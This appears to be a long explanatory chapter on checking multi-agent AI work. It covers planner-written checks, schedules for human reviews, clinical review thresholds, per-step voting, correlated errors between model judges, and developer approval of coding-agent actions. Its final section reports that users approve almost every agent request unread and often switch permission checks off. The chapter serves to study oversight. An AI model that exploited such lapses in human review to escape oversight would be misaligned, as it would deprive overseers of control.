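Sherlock adds general-purpose checks to a plan that already exists. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, in which the planner writes specific checks for every subtask when it writes the plan. Some are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a model to judge the output. The agents that do the subtasks never see the overall task, so the checks for each subtask have to include the parts of the overall task that matter for it.

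If any check fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again, with up to three attempts by default. If those attempts fail, the planner writes a new plan and the run starts over. VeriMAP has less need to limit its checks because many of them are code, which costs very little to run. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, it ran about 14 Python checks per task. Checks and retries generally added roughly a tenth of a cent per task.

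One math problem shows what a specific check can do. It asks whether there is a value of *x* for which

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

has no solution for *a*. Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero when *x* is 2 or −2, so an agent proposed both values. But at −2 the numerator is zero too, and the equation holds for every *a*. A general-purpose verifier saw only the previous step and approved the answer. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to this step and written a Python check on the result, which rejected −2, and the agent then found the correct answer.

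Xu and colleagues compared four set-ups. One was a single agent using GPT-4.1. The other three used GPT-4.1 to plan and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to do the work.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Plan, no checks | Plan, general checks | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
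| GSM8K (school math) | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition math) | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Without checks, splitting up the work made the results worse on every benchmark, partly because a weaker model did the subtasks. VeriMAP more than made up the loss, but it beat the single agent by only 0.4 points on competition math. Its advantage over general checks comes partly from the data format, because VeriMAP's agents exchanged data in named fields while the agents in the other two pipelines passed plain text.

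On BigCodeBench-Hard, the general checks passed wrong solutions on 71.6% of tasks. This pipeline got exactly that share of tasks wrong, so the checks seem to have passed everything. VeriMAP's checks passed wrong solutions on 23% of tasks but rejected correct ones on 22%. On competition math, VeriMAP's checks passed wrong answers on 55% of tasks, so most of its remaining errors there got through its checks.

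Specific checks can also be worse than general ones. On MultiHopRAG, where nearly all of VeriMAP's checks were written as instructions for a model rather than as code, general checks did better by 10 points with o3 as the planner and by about 14 with Claude Sonnet 4.

VeriMAP also depends on the planner reading the request correctly. If the planner misreads "cost", its checks will contain the same mistake, and the agents can't notice because they never see the city's request. A person therefore still needs to approve the plan.

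## Literature reviews and websites: when a person should step in

A person who has approved the plan may want to check the work again before it is finished, but usually has time for only a few reviews. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, studied how to space a fixed number of reviews over a long job. They conclude that the reviews should start early and the gaps between them should never shrink. The mathematics is sound, but the recommendation to start early depends on how much more effort a late review takes than an early one.

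### The objective and the assumptions

The agent works in *T* stages and adds one piece at each, such as a paragraph or a section of a web page. The person knows what they want, while the agent has only the initial request. At *K* of the stages, the person reads everything written so far and gives feedback. The agent then revises the draft and continues.

Let *wₜ* be the final version of the piece from stage *t*, *zₜ* what the person wanted there, and *c*(*s*) the cost of a review at stage *s*. The best schedule has the lowest value of

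*J* = ∑ E[(*wₜ* − *zₜ*)²] + ∑ *c*(*sₖ*).

The first sum runs over all the stages and measures misalignment, the expected squared difference between the finished work and what the person wanted. The second adds up the costs of the reviews.

Luo and Ding make five assumptions:

- What the person wants at later stages doesn't depend on the drafts the agent has written since the last review.
- The expected error at a stage depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review, not on how far along the job is.
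- The error grows with every further stage without a review.
- A review removes a fixed share of the error from all the stages since the previous review.
- A later review costs more than an earlier one.

They prove that in the best schedule, each gap between reviews is at least as long as the one before it, counting the first gap from the start of the job.

To see why, suppose the reviews come after stages 1, 6 and 9, so the gaps are 1, 5 and 3 stages. Moving the middle review to after stage 4 swaps the last two gaps, making the sequence 1, 3 and 5. The misalignment stays the same because the gap lengths are the same, but the middle review takes less effort. Any schedule in which a gap is shorter than the one before it can be improved in this way.

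The theorem doesn't cover the stretch after the last review. Nobody corrects the errors there, so swapping that stretch with an earlier gap would change the misalignment. The last stretch can therefore be shorter than the gap before it. Equal gaps don't shrink, so even spacing also satisfies the theorem. The theorem alone doesn't show that uneven spacing is better.

### Twelve stages and three reviews

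Suppose a job has 12 stages. The error is 1 at the first stage after a review, 2 at the second, and so on. A review halves the errors since the previous review, and a review at stage *s* costs *s*.

With reviews at stages 1, 4 and 9, the misalignment is

½(1) + ½(1 + 2 + 3) + ½(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) + (1 + 2 + 3) = 17.

The last bracket covers stages 10 to 12, which nobody reviews. The reviews add 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, bringing the total to 31.

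With reviews evenly spaced at stages 3, 6 and 9, the misalignment is 3 × ½(1 + 2 + 3) + (1 + 2 + 3) = 15. The reviews cost 18, so the total is 33. A single review at stage 12 halves the errors of all 12 stages, so the misalignment is ½(1 + 2 + … + 12) = 39. That review costs 12, so the total is 51.

| Reviews at stages | Misalignment | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 0 | 78 |
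| 12 | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| 7 | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| 2, 6 and 12 | 17 | 20 | 37 |
| 3, 6 and 9 | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 17 | 14 | 31 |

The best schedule for three reviews is at stages 1, 4 and 9. Most of its advantage over a single review at the end comes from reviewing earlier, not from reviewing more often. Moving the single review from stage 12 to stage 7 lowers the total from 51 to 36. A review at stage 7 also gives the agent feedback it can use in the remaining stages, while feedback at stage 12 can only improve existing work.

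This model fixes the number of reviews in advance, but repeating the calculation for other numbers shows that the third review adds little. The best schedule with two reviews totals 31.5, and the best with four totals 32.

In Luo and Ding's example, putting the last review at the final stage raises the total. The best schedule that does this reviews stages 2, 6 and 12 and totals 37, which is 6 more than reviewing stages 1, 4 and 9. Both schedules leave the same misalignment, so the difference comes from the reviews. Luo and Ding still find a final-stage review appealing because someone then checks the complete work. Sherlock checks the final stage first because faults there did the most damage in its tests. In Luo and Ding's model, however, an error in the last paragraph matters no more than the same error anywhere else, and a review at the last stage adds more to the total than an earlier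 one.

### What makes early reviews worthwhile

The best schedule starts early only because reviews cost more at later stages. If every review in the example cost the same, the best gaps would differ by at most one stage, as Luo and Ding prove for the general case. Reviewing at stages 4, 8 and 11 would then be one of the best schedules, with a misalignment of 14. If each stage of delay instead added more than 8 to the cost of a review, the best schedule would put the three reviews at stages 1, 2 and 3.

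Luo and Ding also offer a more intuitive explanation, that early feedback quickly narrows down what the person might want. This is plausible, but the model doesn't include it. In the model, a review removes the same share of error at stage 1 as at stage 9, and the error grows back equally fast after both. In the bus report, settling what "cost" means would probably help every later stage permanently, which would be another reason to review early.

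The model also leaves out errors that cause other errors. Its agent makes the best guess it can from the request and the feedback, and its own unreviewed drafts don't mislead it. Evidence on self-conditioning and on errors passed between agents suggests that real agents are more easily misled, which again favors early reviews. But the first assumption fails for a person who discovers what they want by reading a draft, and that person may have little useful to say at stage 1.

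A review takes steadily more work at later stages if the person rereads the whole draft every time. In the model, this rereading has no benefit, because a review improves only the pieces written since the previous one. If the person read only the new pieces, the work of each review would equal the gap before it. The schedule 3, 6 and 9 would then total 15 + 9 = 24, and 1, 4 and 9 would total 17 + 9 = 26, so the evenly spaced schedule would be better.

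People's habits seem to fall between these two cases. In *Atlas* (2026), a study of 14 researchers who use AI agents in their work, 13 reported skimming the output and concentrating on what looked important, and only two reported reading a run's output from beginning to end. Their reviewing time probably doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the output. But ten of the 14 also felt overwhelmed by the volume, so longer output still adds to the burden of reviewing.

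Each review also interrupts the reviewer's other work and requires them to remember what the job was about, however long the text is. This affects how many reviews are worth having, but not where a given number should go. Some late reviews may be easier than early ones. A reviewer can see at a glance whether the layout of a finished web page works, but has to imagine the rest if only the first section is done. Early reviews make most sense for long texts in which any part may depend on any other, so that the reviewer has to reread everything.

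### Two experiments in which a model played the person

Luo and Ding tested five schedules with three reviews each, and one with no reviews, on ten-stage jobs. Language models played the agent, the reviewer and the judge of the finished work, and no people took part.

In the first experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the related-work section, a short literature review, for each of 40 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. It had only the paper's title and abstract, and wrote one paragraph per stage. The reviewer, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared the draft with the paper's published related-work section and gave feedback. In a separate call, DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored the results from 1 to 10 for coverage and factual accuracy. The measure of reviewing effort was the total length, in tokens, of the drafts the reviewer read.

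In the second experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash built ten web pages, one section at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed screenshots against a design document that the agent never saw. It also scored the finished pages on how well they matched the intent and how clear their layout was. Here the cost was the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews took place.

In both experiments, the judge scored the six versions of each job three times, in a different random order each time, and the researchers used the median score on each criterion. The table gives average quality with its standard error, which measures how much the average could vary by chance.

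| Reviews at stages | Literature: tokens read | Literature: quality | Web pages: cost | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 10 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 14 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 15 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 24 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

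These experiments isolate timing much better than Singh and Pawar's did, because under every schedule with reviews, the same reviewer had the same sources, the same power to get the work revised and the same number of chances.

For the literature reviews, timing made no clear difference to quality. Reviewing a draft three times raised its score by about one point regardless of when the reviews took place, and average scores under the five schedules differed by only 0.20. Waiting until stage 7 produced work as good as starting at stage 1, apparently because the agent could still rewrite its earlier paragraphs. The late schedule cost more only because the drafts were longer by then.

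On the web pages, timing did matter. Pages reviewed at stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 1.16 points higher than pages reviewed at stages 7, 8 and 9. In one example, the page with late reviews lacked a required news section that the page with earlier reviews had. But pages reviewed at stages 1, 2 and 3 scored lowest of the five schedules, probably because the agent then built seven sections with no further feedback. The nearly even schedule of 2, 5 and 8 came within 0.18 points of the best, a gap too small to tell them apart with ten pages.

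Luo and Ding take the results as support for their theorem, because the schedules with the best balance of quality and cost all have gaps that don't shrink. This is weak support, since four of the five schedules have such gaps and only the late one (stages 7, 8 and 9) doesn't. The late schedule was also bound to have a high cost, because both measures of cost rise with the stage. The theorem's main assumption is that cost rises this way, and neither experiment tested it by timing people.

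They also show that their model can produce the winning schedules with suitable parameter values, but they chose those values afterwards instead of measuring them. For the literature reviews, the values imply that reviews at stages 1, 4 and 9 remove around 90% of the misalignment, but in the experiment the distance from a perfect score of 10 shrank by only 19%. The model seems to describe the web pages better, as one of their examples implies a 69% reduction and the distance shrank by 60%. These comparisons are rough because judges' scores aren't squared errors.

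None of the schedules included a review at stage 10, so the experiments did not directly test an end review. The costs also exclude the agent's rework, and reducing rework is usually the clearest advantage of early checks.

### READY: measuring how much review an agent needs

An operator can also choose a review policy by trying it on real cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for doing this, developed mostly at the AI data company Scale AI. READY looks for the cheapest policy that makes the agent and its reviewers reliable enough together. It has three phases:

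1. The agent works through a set of representative cases, and an evaluator records which runs succeeded.
2. A search over the possible review policies finds the cheapest one that reaches the target on some of these cases.
3. The operator freezes that policy and tests it on the remaining cases, which had no part in the choice.

The policy qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. This guards against accepting a policy that did well in the second phase by luck.

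The example comes from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 750 cases based on real patients' hospital records. In one kind of case, the agent must decide whether a patient in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the time of the scan, work out the patient's normal level of creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail), check the later readings, rule out long-term dialysis and apply the clinical definition. It answers "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", and states how confident it is.

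If the stated confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician. Otherwise the system accepts the answer. Let *a* be the share of cases accepted, *p* the share of those that are correct, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

*R* = *ap* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems, using 375 cases to choose each threshold and another 375 to test it. Their target was 76%, but to allow for luck they chose thresholds that reached 81% on the first half. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of the test cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%, a difference of 36 cases. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 86%.

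Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. About 84% of its accepted answers were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Reviewing only some cases can make sense when confidence helps predict mistakes. The old inspection result, that a factory should inspect either every item at a stage or none, assumes that nobody knows in advance which items are more likely to be bad.

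The exact percentages depend heavily on how finely each system reports its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used so few different confidence values that only a threshold that sent every case to review was high enough. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached an estimated 76.2%, but it didn't qualify because the lower bound was 72.5%. A simpler rule sent every "not enough data" and "medically ambiguous" answer to a clinician, along with the less confident of the other answers. It needed slightly less review on average across all the targets tested, 48.9% compared with 53.0%.

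Checking only whether an answer is correct can also miss prohibited shortcuts. When a run had to avoid these shortcuts as well to count as successful, Sonnet 5 needed review on 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 46.9%. The difference between them shrank from 9.6 percentage points to 5.3.

### The reviewer's catch rate is an assumption

No clinician reviewed the cases that the policies selected. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and calculated the confidence bound as if this figure were certain. If the figure is 80%, reviewers need to check 41.6% of Sonnet 5's cases and 68.8% of GPT-5.4's to meet the same target. Clinicians could easily be less accurate on these cases than they usually are, because the policies select cases that were difficult for the agent.

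How an agent's run is displayed probably affects reviewers' accuracy too. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw the run as a workflow recalled significantly more of its major steps than people who saw it as a chat. The workflow helped people find errors more clearly when those errors were directly visible in its structure.

An operator can measure reviewers in the same way that researchers measure automatic checks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends putting known bad outputs among the work awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer, and slowing down or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it. (Tired reviewers are a particular problem for coding agents.)

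*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that in some settings no amount of extra AI output can replace expert judgments of quality. Records of an agent's runs can show how often its answers pass an automatic check, but not necessarily whether they meet an expert's standards.

### Calculating a schedule or measuring one

In READY's medical test, every review came after the agent had finished. The test therefore covered which cases a person should see, but not when in a run the person should step in, which is the subject of Luo and Ding's theorem. The framework also allows reviews during a run, but Chatrath and colleagues leave large-scale tests of them to future work.

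Comparing review schedules is difficult in practice because a review during a run changes everything after it. The researchers could try any number of thresholds for end review on the same saved runs, but they would have to run the agent again for each schedule. A job with 12 stages has 220 possible schedules with three reviews, so testing them all on 375 cases would take 82,500 runs and 247,500 reviews.

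Theory can narrow the search to the 53 of the 220 schedules whose gaps don't shrink. Luo and Ding also give a short procedure that finds the best schedule under a simple model of how error grows, provided the operator can estimate how much error a review removes and how quickly its cost rises. The procedure starts with one stage in each gap and adds the remaining stages one by one, each time to the gap or final stretch where another stage adds least to the total. For the 12-stage example, it returns 1, 4 and 9. An operator could compare that schedule with an even one and a plain end review on real jobs with real reviewers.

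The best schedule in the comparison might be one that the theorem rules out, because real stages differ. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models a three-stage workflow. Each stage has its own error rate and its own specialist, who corrects some of the errors. Suppose one stage is wrong 10% of the time and its specialist corrects 90% of the errors, while another is wrong 20% of the time and its specialist corrects 30%. A review raises the first stage's success rate from 90% to 99% and the second's from 80% to 86%. If the workflow succeeds only when every stage is right, reviewing the more reliable stage helps more. Reviews can also train the specialist and improve the AI, so the review that helps most today may not help most in the long run.

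A measured policy can also respond to what happens in a particular run. The system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* has the agent review its results after carrying out a plan, making 10 tool calls or working for 5 minutes, and the operator can change these limits. Similar triggers could call in a person when a run becomes unusually long or a tool fails. But triggers based on the agent's confidence have a serious gap. An agent that takes "cost" to mean purchase price may be confident in every figure it reports, so the city would still need at least one early review regardless of the agent's confidence.

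## A million steps without an error: checking every step by vote

People can review only a small part of a long job, but an operator can check every step when each check takes no more than a few short calls to a cheap model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that checked every step this way and completed a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. At each move, the same model answered several times, and the run continued only when one answer was far enough ahead of the others. MAKER had no answer key, so the only evidence the vote used was the model's agreement with itself.

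### The puzzle and the agents

In Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Models that write out the whole solution in one go can usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but they fail almost every time with more. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would make about 1,000 mistakes on 20 disks.

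MAKER gives every move to a new agent. The agent receives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that needs no planning. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The agent replies with its move and the resulting position. The next agent receives both, but not the reasoning behind them.

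Before counting a vote, a program discards replies that show signs of confusion, a method Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. It rejects replies that exceed 750 tokens or have the wrong format, such as those listing a position in which a disk is missing or appears twice. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. Red-flagging helped more by reducing the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. A program that repaired badly formatted replies instead of rejecting them left more of these double errors.

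### How a vote decides a step

Voting on a move ends when one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. With *k* = 2, the right answer could win with the votes right, wrong, right, right, a sequence that has probability *p*³(1 − *p*). If every vote is switched, the sequence becomes wrong, right, wrong, wrong, and the wrong answer wins. That sequence has probability *p*(1 − *p*)³, so the first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))² times as likely as the second.

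Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image, and the ratio is always (*p*/(1 − *p*))*ᵏ*, because the winner always has exactly *k* more votes. The right answer is therefore that many times as likely to win as the wrong one, which gives

P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*).

A run of *s* steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power *s*. For a chance of success of at least *t*, the lead has to be

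*k* ≥ ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*),

rounded up to a whole number.

If *p* is 99% in the 20-disk puzzle, a lead of 3 makes the right answer 99³, or 970,299, times as likely to win each step as a wrong one. Over 1,048,575 steps, the run still averages about 1.08 wrong steps and succeeds only 34% of the time, well below the 95% target. With a lead of 4, it succeeds 98.9% of the time, which meets the target.

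A vote adds one to the right answer's lead with probability *p* and subtracts one otherwise, so the lead grows by 2*p* − 1 per vote on average. Reaching a lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes. These are the requirements for a 95% chance of solving the puzzle:

| Accuracy per vote | Lead needed | Votes per step | Votes in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
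| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |

The length of a run matters much less than accuracy. At 99% accuracy, a run of a billion steps needs a lead of 6 and takes about 1,500 times as many votes as a run of a million steps, for 1,000 times the length. In general, the number of votes grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, where *s* is the number of steps.

However, the cost of a run depends heavily on how many moves each agent makes. An agent that makes several moves casts a correct vote only if every move is right. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with 99% accuracy per move, giving each agent 10 moves adds 9% to the cost of the run, and 100 moves doubles it. With 1,000 moves per agent, the run costs about 17,000 times as much, because almost no agent gets through its whole sequence correctly. Redoing a whole pipeline after an end review has the same weakness,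 because each attempt must get every step right.

### What happened in the run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's error rate on a sample of steps and used the formulas to project its cost. Small models without a separate reasoning phase were the cheapest. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini because its service was more reliable. They estimated that using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. With a lead of 3, the run needed at least 3.1 million replies. The shortest replies in the first round had 256 tokens, so total output was probably more than 800 million tokens.

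All 1,048,575 moves were correct. Most steps needed only the minimum three votes, but step 10241 took 18 rounds. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and sample replies from that step show that some agents read one list backwards. They took disk 14 for the top disk when it was at the bottom, and proposed moving disk 13 onto it. Some of them then wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end, so their votes counted for two different answers. If MAKER had compared only the moves, those votes would have counted together against the correct move.

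An earlier test had not revealed any such step. GPT-4.1 mini ran the same 10,000 steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. But at an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run contains only about ten errors. Even if one error in ten tended to recur, a test of this size would show no repeated errors about a third of the time.

### Which conditions a report doesn't meet

MAKER succeeded under four conditions. Each step was tiny and had one right answer, the researchers supplied the strategy, each agent passed the exact position to the next, and errors on the same step were nearly independent. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's own account of the work, describes the achievement as executing a known plan.

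Some of the work on a report, such as copying a price from a table or adding up a column, comes close to these conditions, but writing the text does not. Two good opening paragraphs for the bus report would share few sentences, so a vote that requires exact matches might never end. Meyerson and colleagues suggest letting a model decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model could also make mistakes. Design has a similar problem, because several battery sizes may be defensible.

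A vote on each step also can't repair a wrong plan. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a system that had to find an earl's paternal grandmother. The small model that divided up the task asked for the earl's mother instead of his father. The search agent answered every question correctly, but the final answer was wrong. More votes on each search wouldn't have helped, because the error was in the questions. In research, a plan often has to change with the findings, so nobody can supply the whole strategy in advance.

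Hand-offs in ordinary agent systems are also far from exact. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) used 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, in which annotators had marked the failures. They found misalignment between agents in 53.3% of the runs.

The steps also differ in risk. In the research runs that *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined, retrieval steps were frequent but went wrong relatively rarely, while decisions and final answers had much higher error rates. Requiring the same lead at every step would therefore use most of the votes where they help least. Errors were also less damaging than in the puzzle, as 36.9% of the successful runs contained at least one error.

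### A puzzle that voting can't solve

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested single-step agents with voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle with harder steps. In it, *n* red and *n* blue pieces start on opposite sides of an empty cell and have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. With o4-mini and a required lead of 3 votes, the method solved the puzzle in 76% of runs when *n* was 11, but in only 16% when *n* was 12 (168 moves), even though the strategy was again in the prompt.

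The model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. On those few, voting makes an error more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time on a move, voting until one answer leads by 3 selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 selects it less than 2% of the time. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more sampling can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged.

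LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's own method, also starts by generating several separate answers for each step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes eight-move sequences from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD then takes the disputed move from each sequence and puts it to a vote. A model that gets a move wrong in isolation may get it right in a longer sequence, because it can detect that the wrong move causes problems later.

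This raised success to 56% when *n* was 12 but used 4.4 times as many tokens as plain voting. LEAD solved 76% of runs when *n* was 13. Its weakness is that it accepts a wrong answer without further checks if all the initial answers agree. For GPT-5.2 on a larger puzzle, the researchers increased the number of initial answers to 70 to make such unanimous errors less likely.

A simpler check might have caught many of the errors. On its hardest steps, o4-mini typically dropped a piece from a long row of identical ones, which left the board one cell short. A program that counted the cells would reject every such answer before the vote, much as MAKER's program rejected positions with missing disks. Pushkin and Abbé didn't allow the models any external tools because they wanted to measure what the models could do alone.

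Meyerson and colleagues also let agents vote on how to divide a problem, and this approach solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in their test. For less regular work, researchers have begun to compare evidence instead of counting votes. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a method in which an agent compares several complete attempts at a task and is told to trust what the tools returned over what the earlier agents concluded. One attempt with a clear tool result can outweigh many that reached another answer by reasoning. For the bus report, one agent that found the manufacturer's current price list would outweigh five that agreed on an old price.

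### Different models, same mistakes

Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps differed from model to model, which suggests mixing models in the vote. But different models can also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models picked randomly among the wrong options. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

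Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. A stronger checker may therefore catch more errors overall, but a larger share of the errors it misses may be ones it has in common with the worker. When a model served as judge, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones.

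These figures measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. Some of the agreement may also come from the test. Many models would choose a tempting wrong option, and where the answer key is mistaken, the most accurate models would be marked wrong together. The puzzle errors were slips in copying a position, whereas exam questions mostly depend on what a model has learned, and models learn from much the same texts. This may be why mistakes differed between models in the puzzle study but coincided in the exam study.

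Panels of model judges show what the overlap does to a vote. If the errors of *N* judges have an average correlation of φ, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives the number of independent judges they are worth as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)φ).

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 50 times the most that independent errors would produce. Ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors.

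### Checks that fail on different errors

Shared errors weaken gates in a row too. Two checks that each catch 80% of errors together miss 4% if they are independent and 20% if they share every blind spot. For anything in between, with a miss rate *m* and a correlation φ between the misses, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*).

If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes have the nine judges' correlation of 0.391, both checks miss about 10% of errors. The second check then catches half of what the first one missed, instead of the four-fifths it would catch if their mistakes were independent.

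Adding more checks of the same kind improves results only slowly. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives an example in which half of the work is wrong at the start, each gate catches 70% of errors, and the correlation between gates is 0.3. If the gates were independent, 99.8% of the work that passed five of them would be right. With the correlation, the figure is 95.3% after five gates and only about 98% after ten.

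In Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, three identical gates missed mostly the same errors. The researchers also examined the first agent's notes with two very different checks, a program with reference values and a model with no sources. The program missed 8.1% of the errors and the model missed 28%. 2.3% of the errors got past both, which is the share expected if the checks were independent (0.081 × 0.28). On later texts the overlap was greater, probably because neither check could find a figure that an agent had left out.

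The program and the model were nearly independent because they relied on different evidence. A program that compares a bus price with the manufacturer's page will catch two swapped digits even if the price still looks reasonable. If the page itself is missing a digit, the program will pass the copied price, but a model may flag it as far from what a bus usually costs. A third checker, looking for errors of interpretation, would need the city's original request but not the price list.

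Using different models but giving them all the same notes is a weaker form of variety. Decades ago, software engineers had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the best-known test of this approach, by Knight and Leveson in 1986, in which the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work identified gaps and ambiguities in the specification as an important cause. Checkers that all read the same ambiguous request can fail together for the same reason.

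An operator can measure how much two checks' misses overlap by planting 100 errors and recording which ones each check misses. If each check misses 20 and they have 4 of those errors in common, they are behaving independently. If they have 15 in common, the second check catches only a quarter of the errors the first misses, and the money would be better spent on a check that uses different evidence.

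## Coding agents: approving each step or reviewing the finished change

A program that counts votes works as well on its thousandth check as on its first, but a person gets tired and has other work to do. Software development is a good place to measure these human limits because developers already check coding agents in two ways. They can approve individual actions before the agent takes them, which makes each approval a small checkpoint, and they can review the finished change before merging it into the shared code, which is a check at the end.

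Approving each step and reviewing the finished change cover different errors. A developer approving each step can correctly refuse to let an agent delete a folder, even without knowing whether the agent's new code works. A reviewer of the finished change reads the code, but only after any such deletion has happened.

### Approving almost everything

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked by default for approval before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them.

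The approval rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous requests a developer catches. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful developer rejects all 10, plus 20 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently. A careless developer lets all 10 through and rejects 30 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but their catch rates are 100% and zero.

Other figures from the same post strengthen the evidence of inattention. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't approve everything, though a plan gives them more to disagree with and a rejection may only mean that they prefer another approach. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands automatically, many of them broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions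 started with the permission checks switched off.

Experienced users rely less on approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but more by watching and stepping in than by approving actions in advance.

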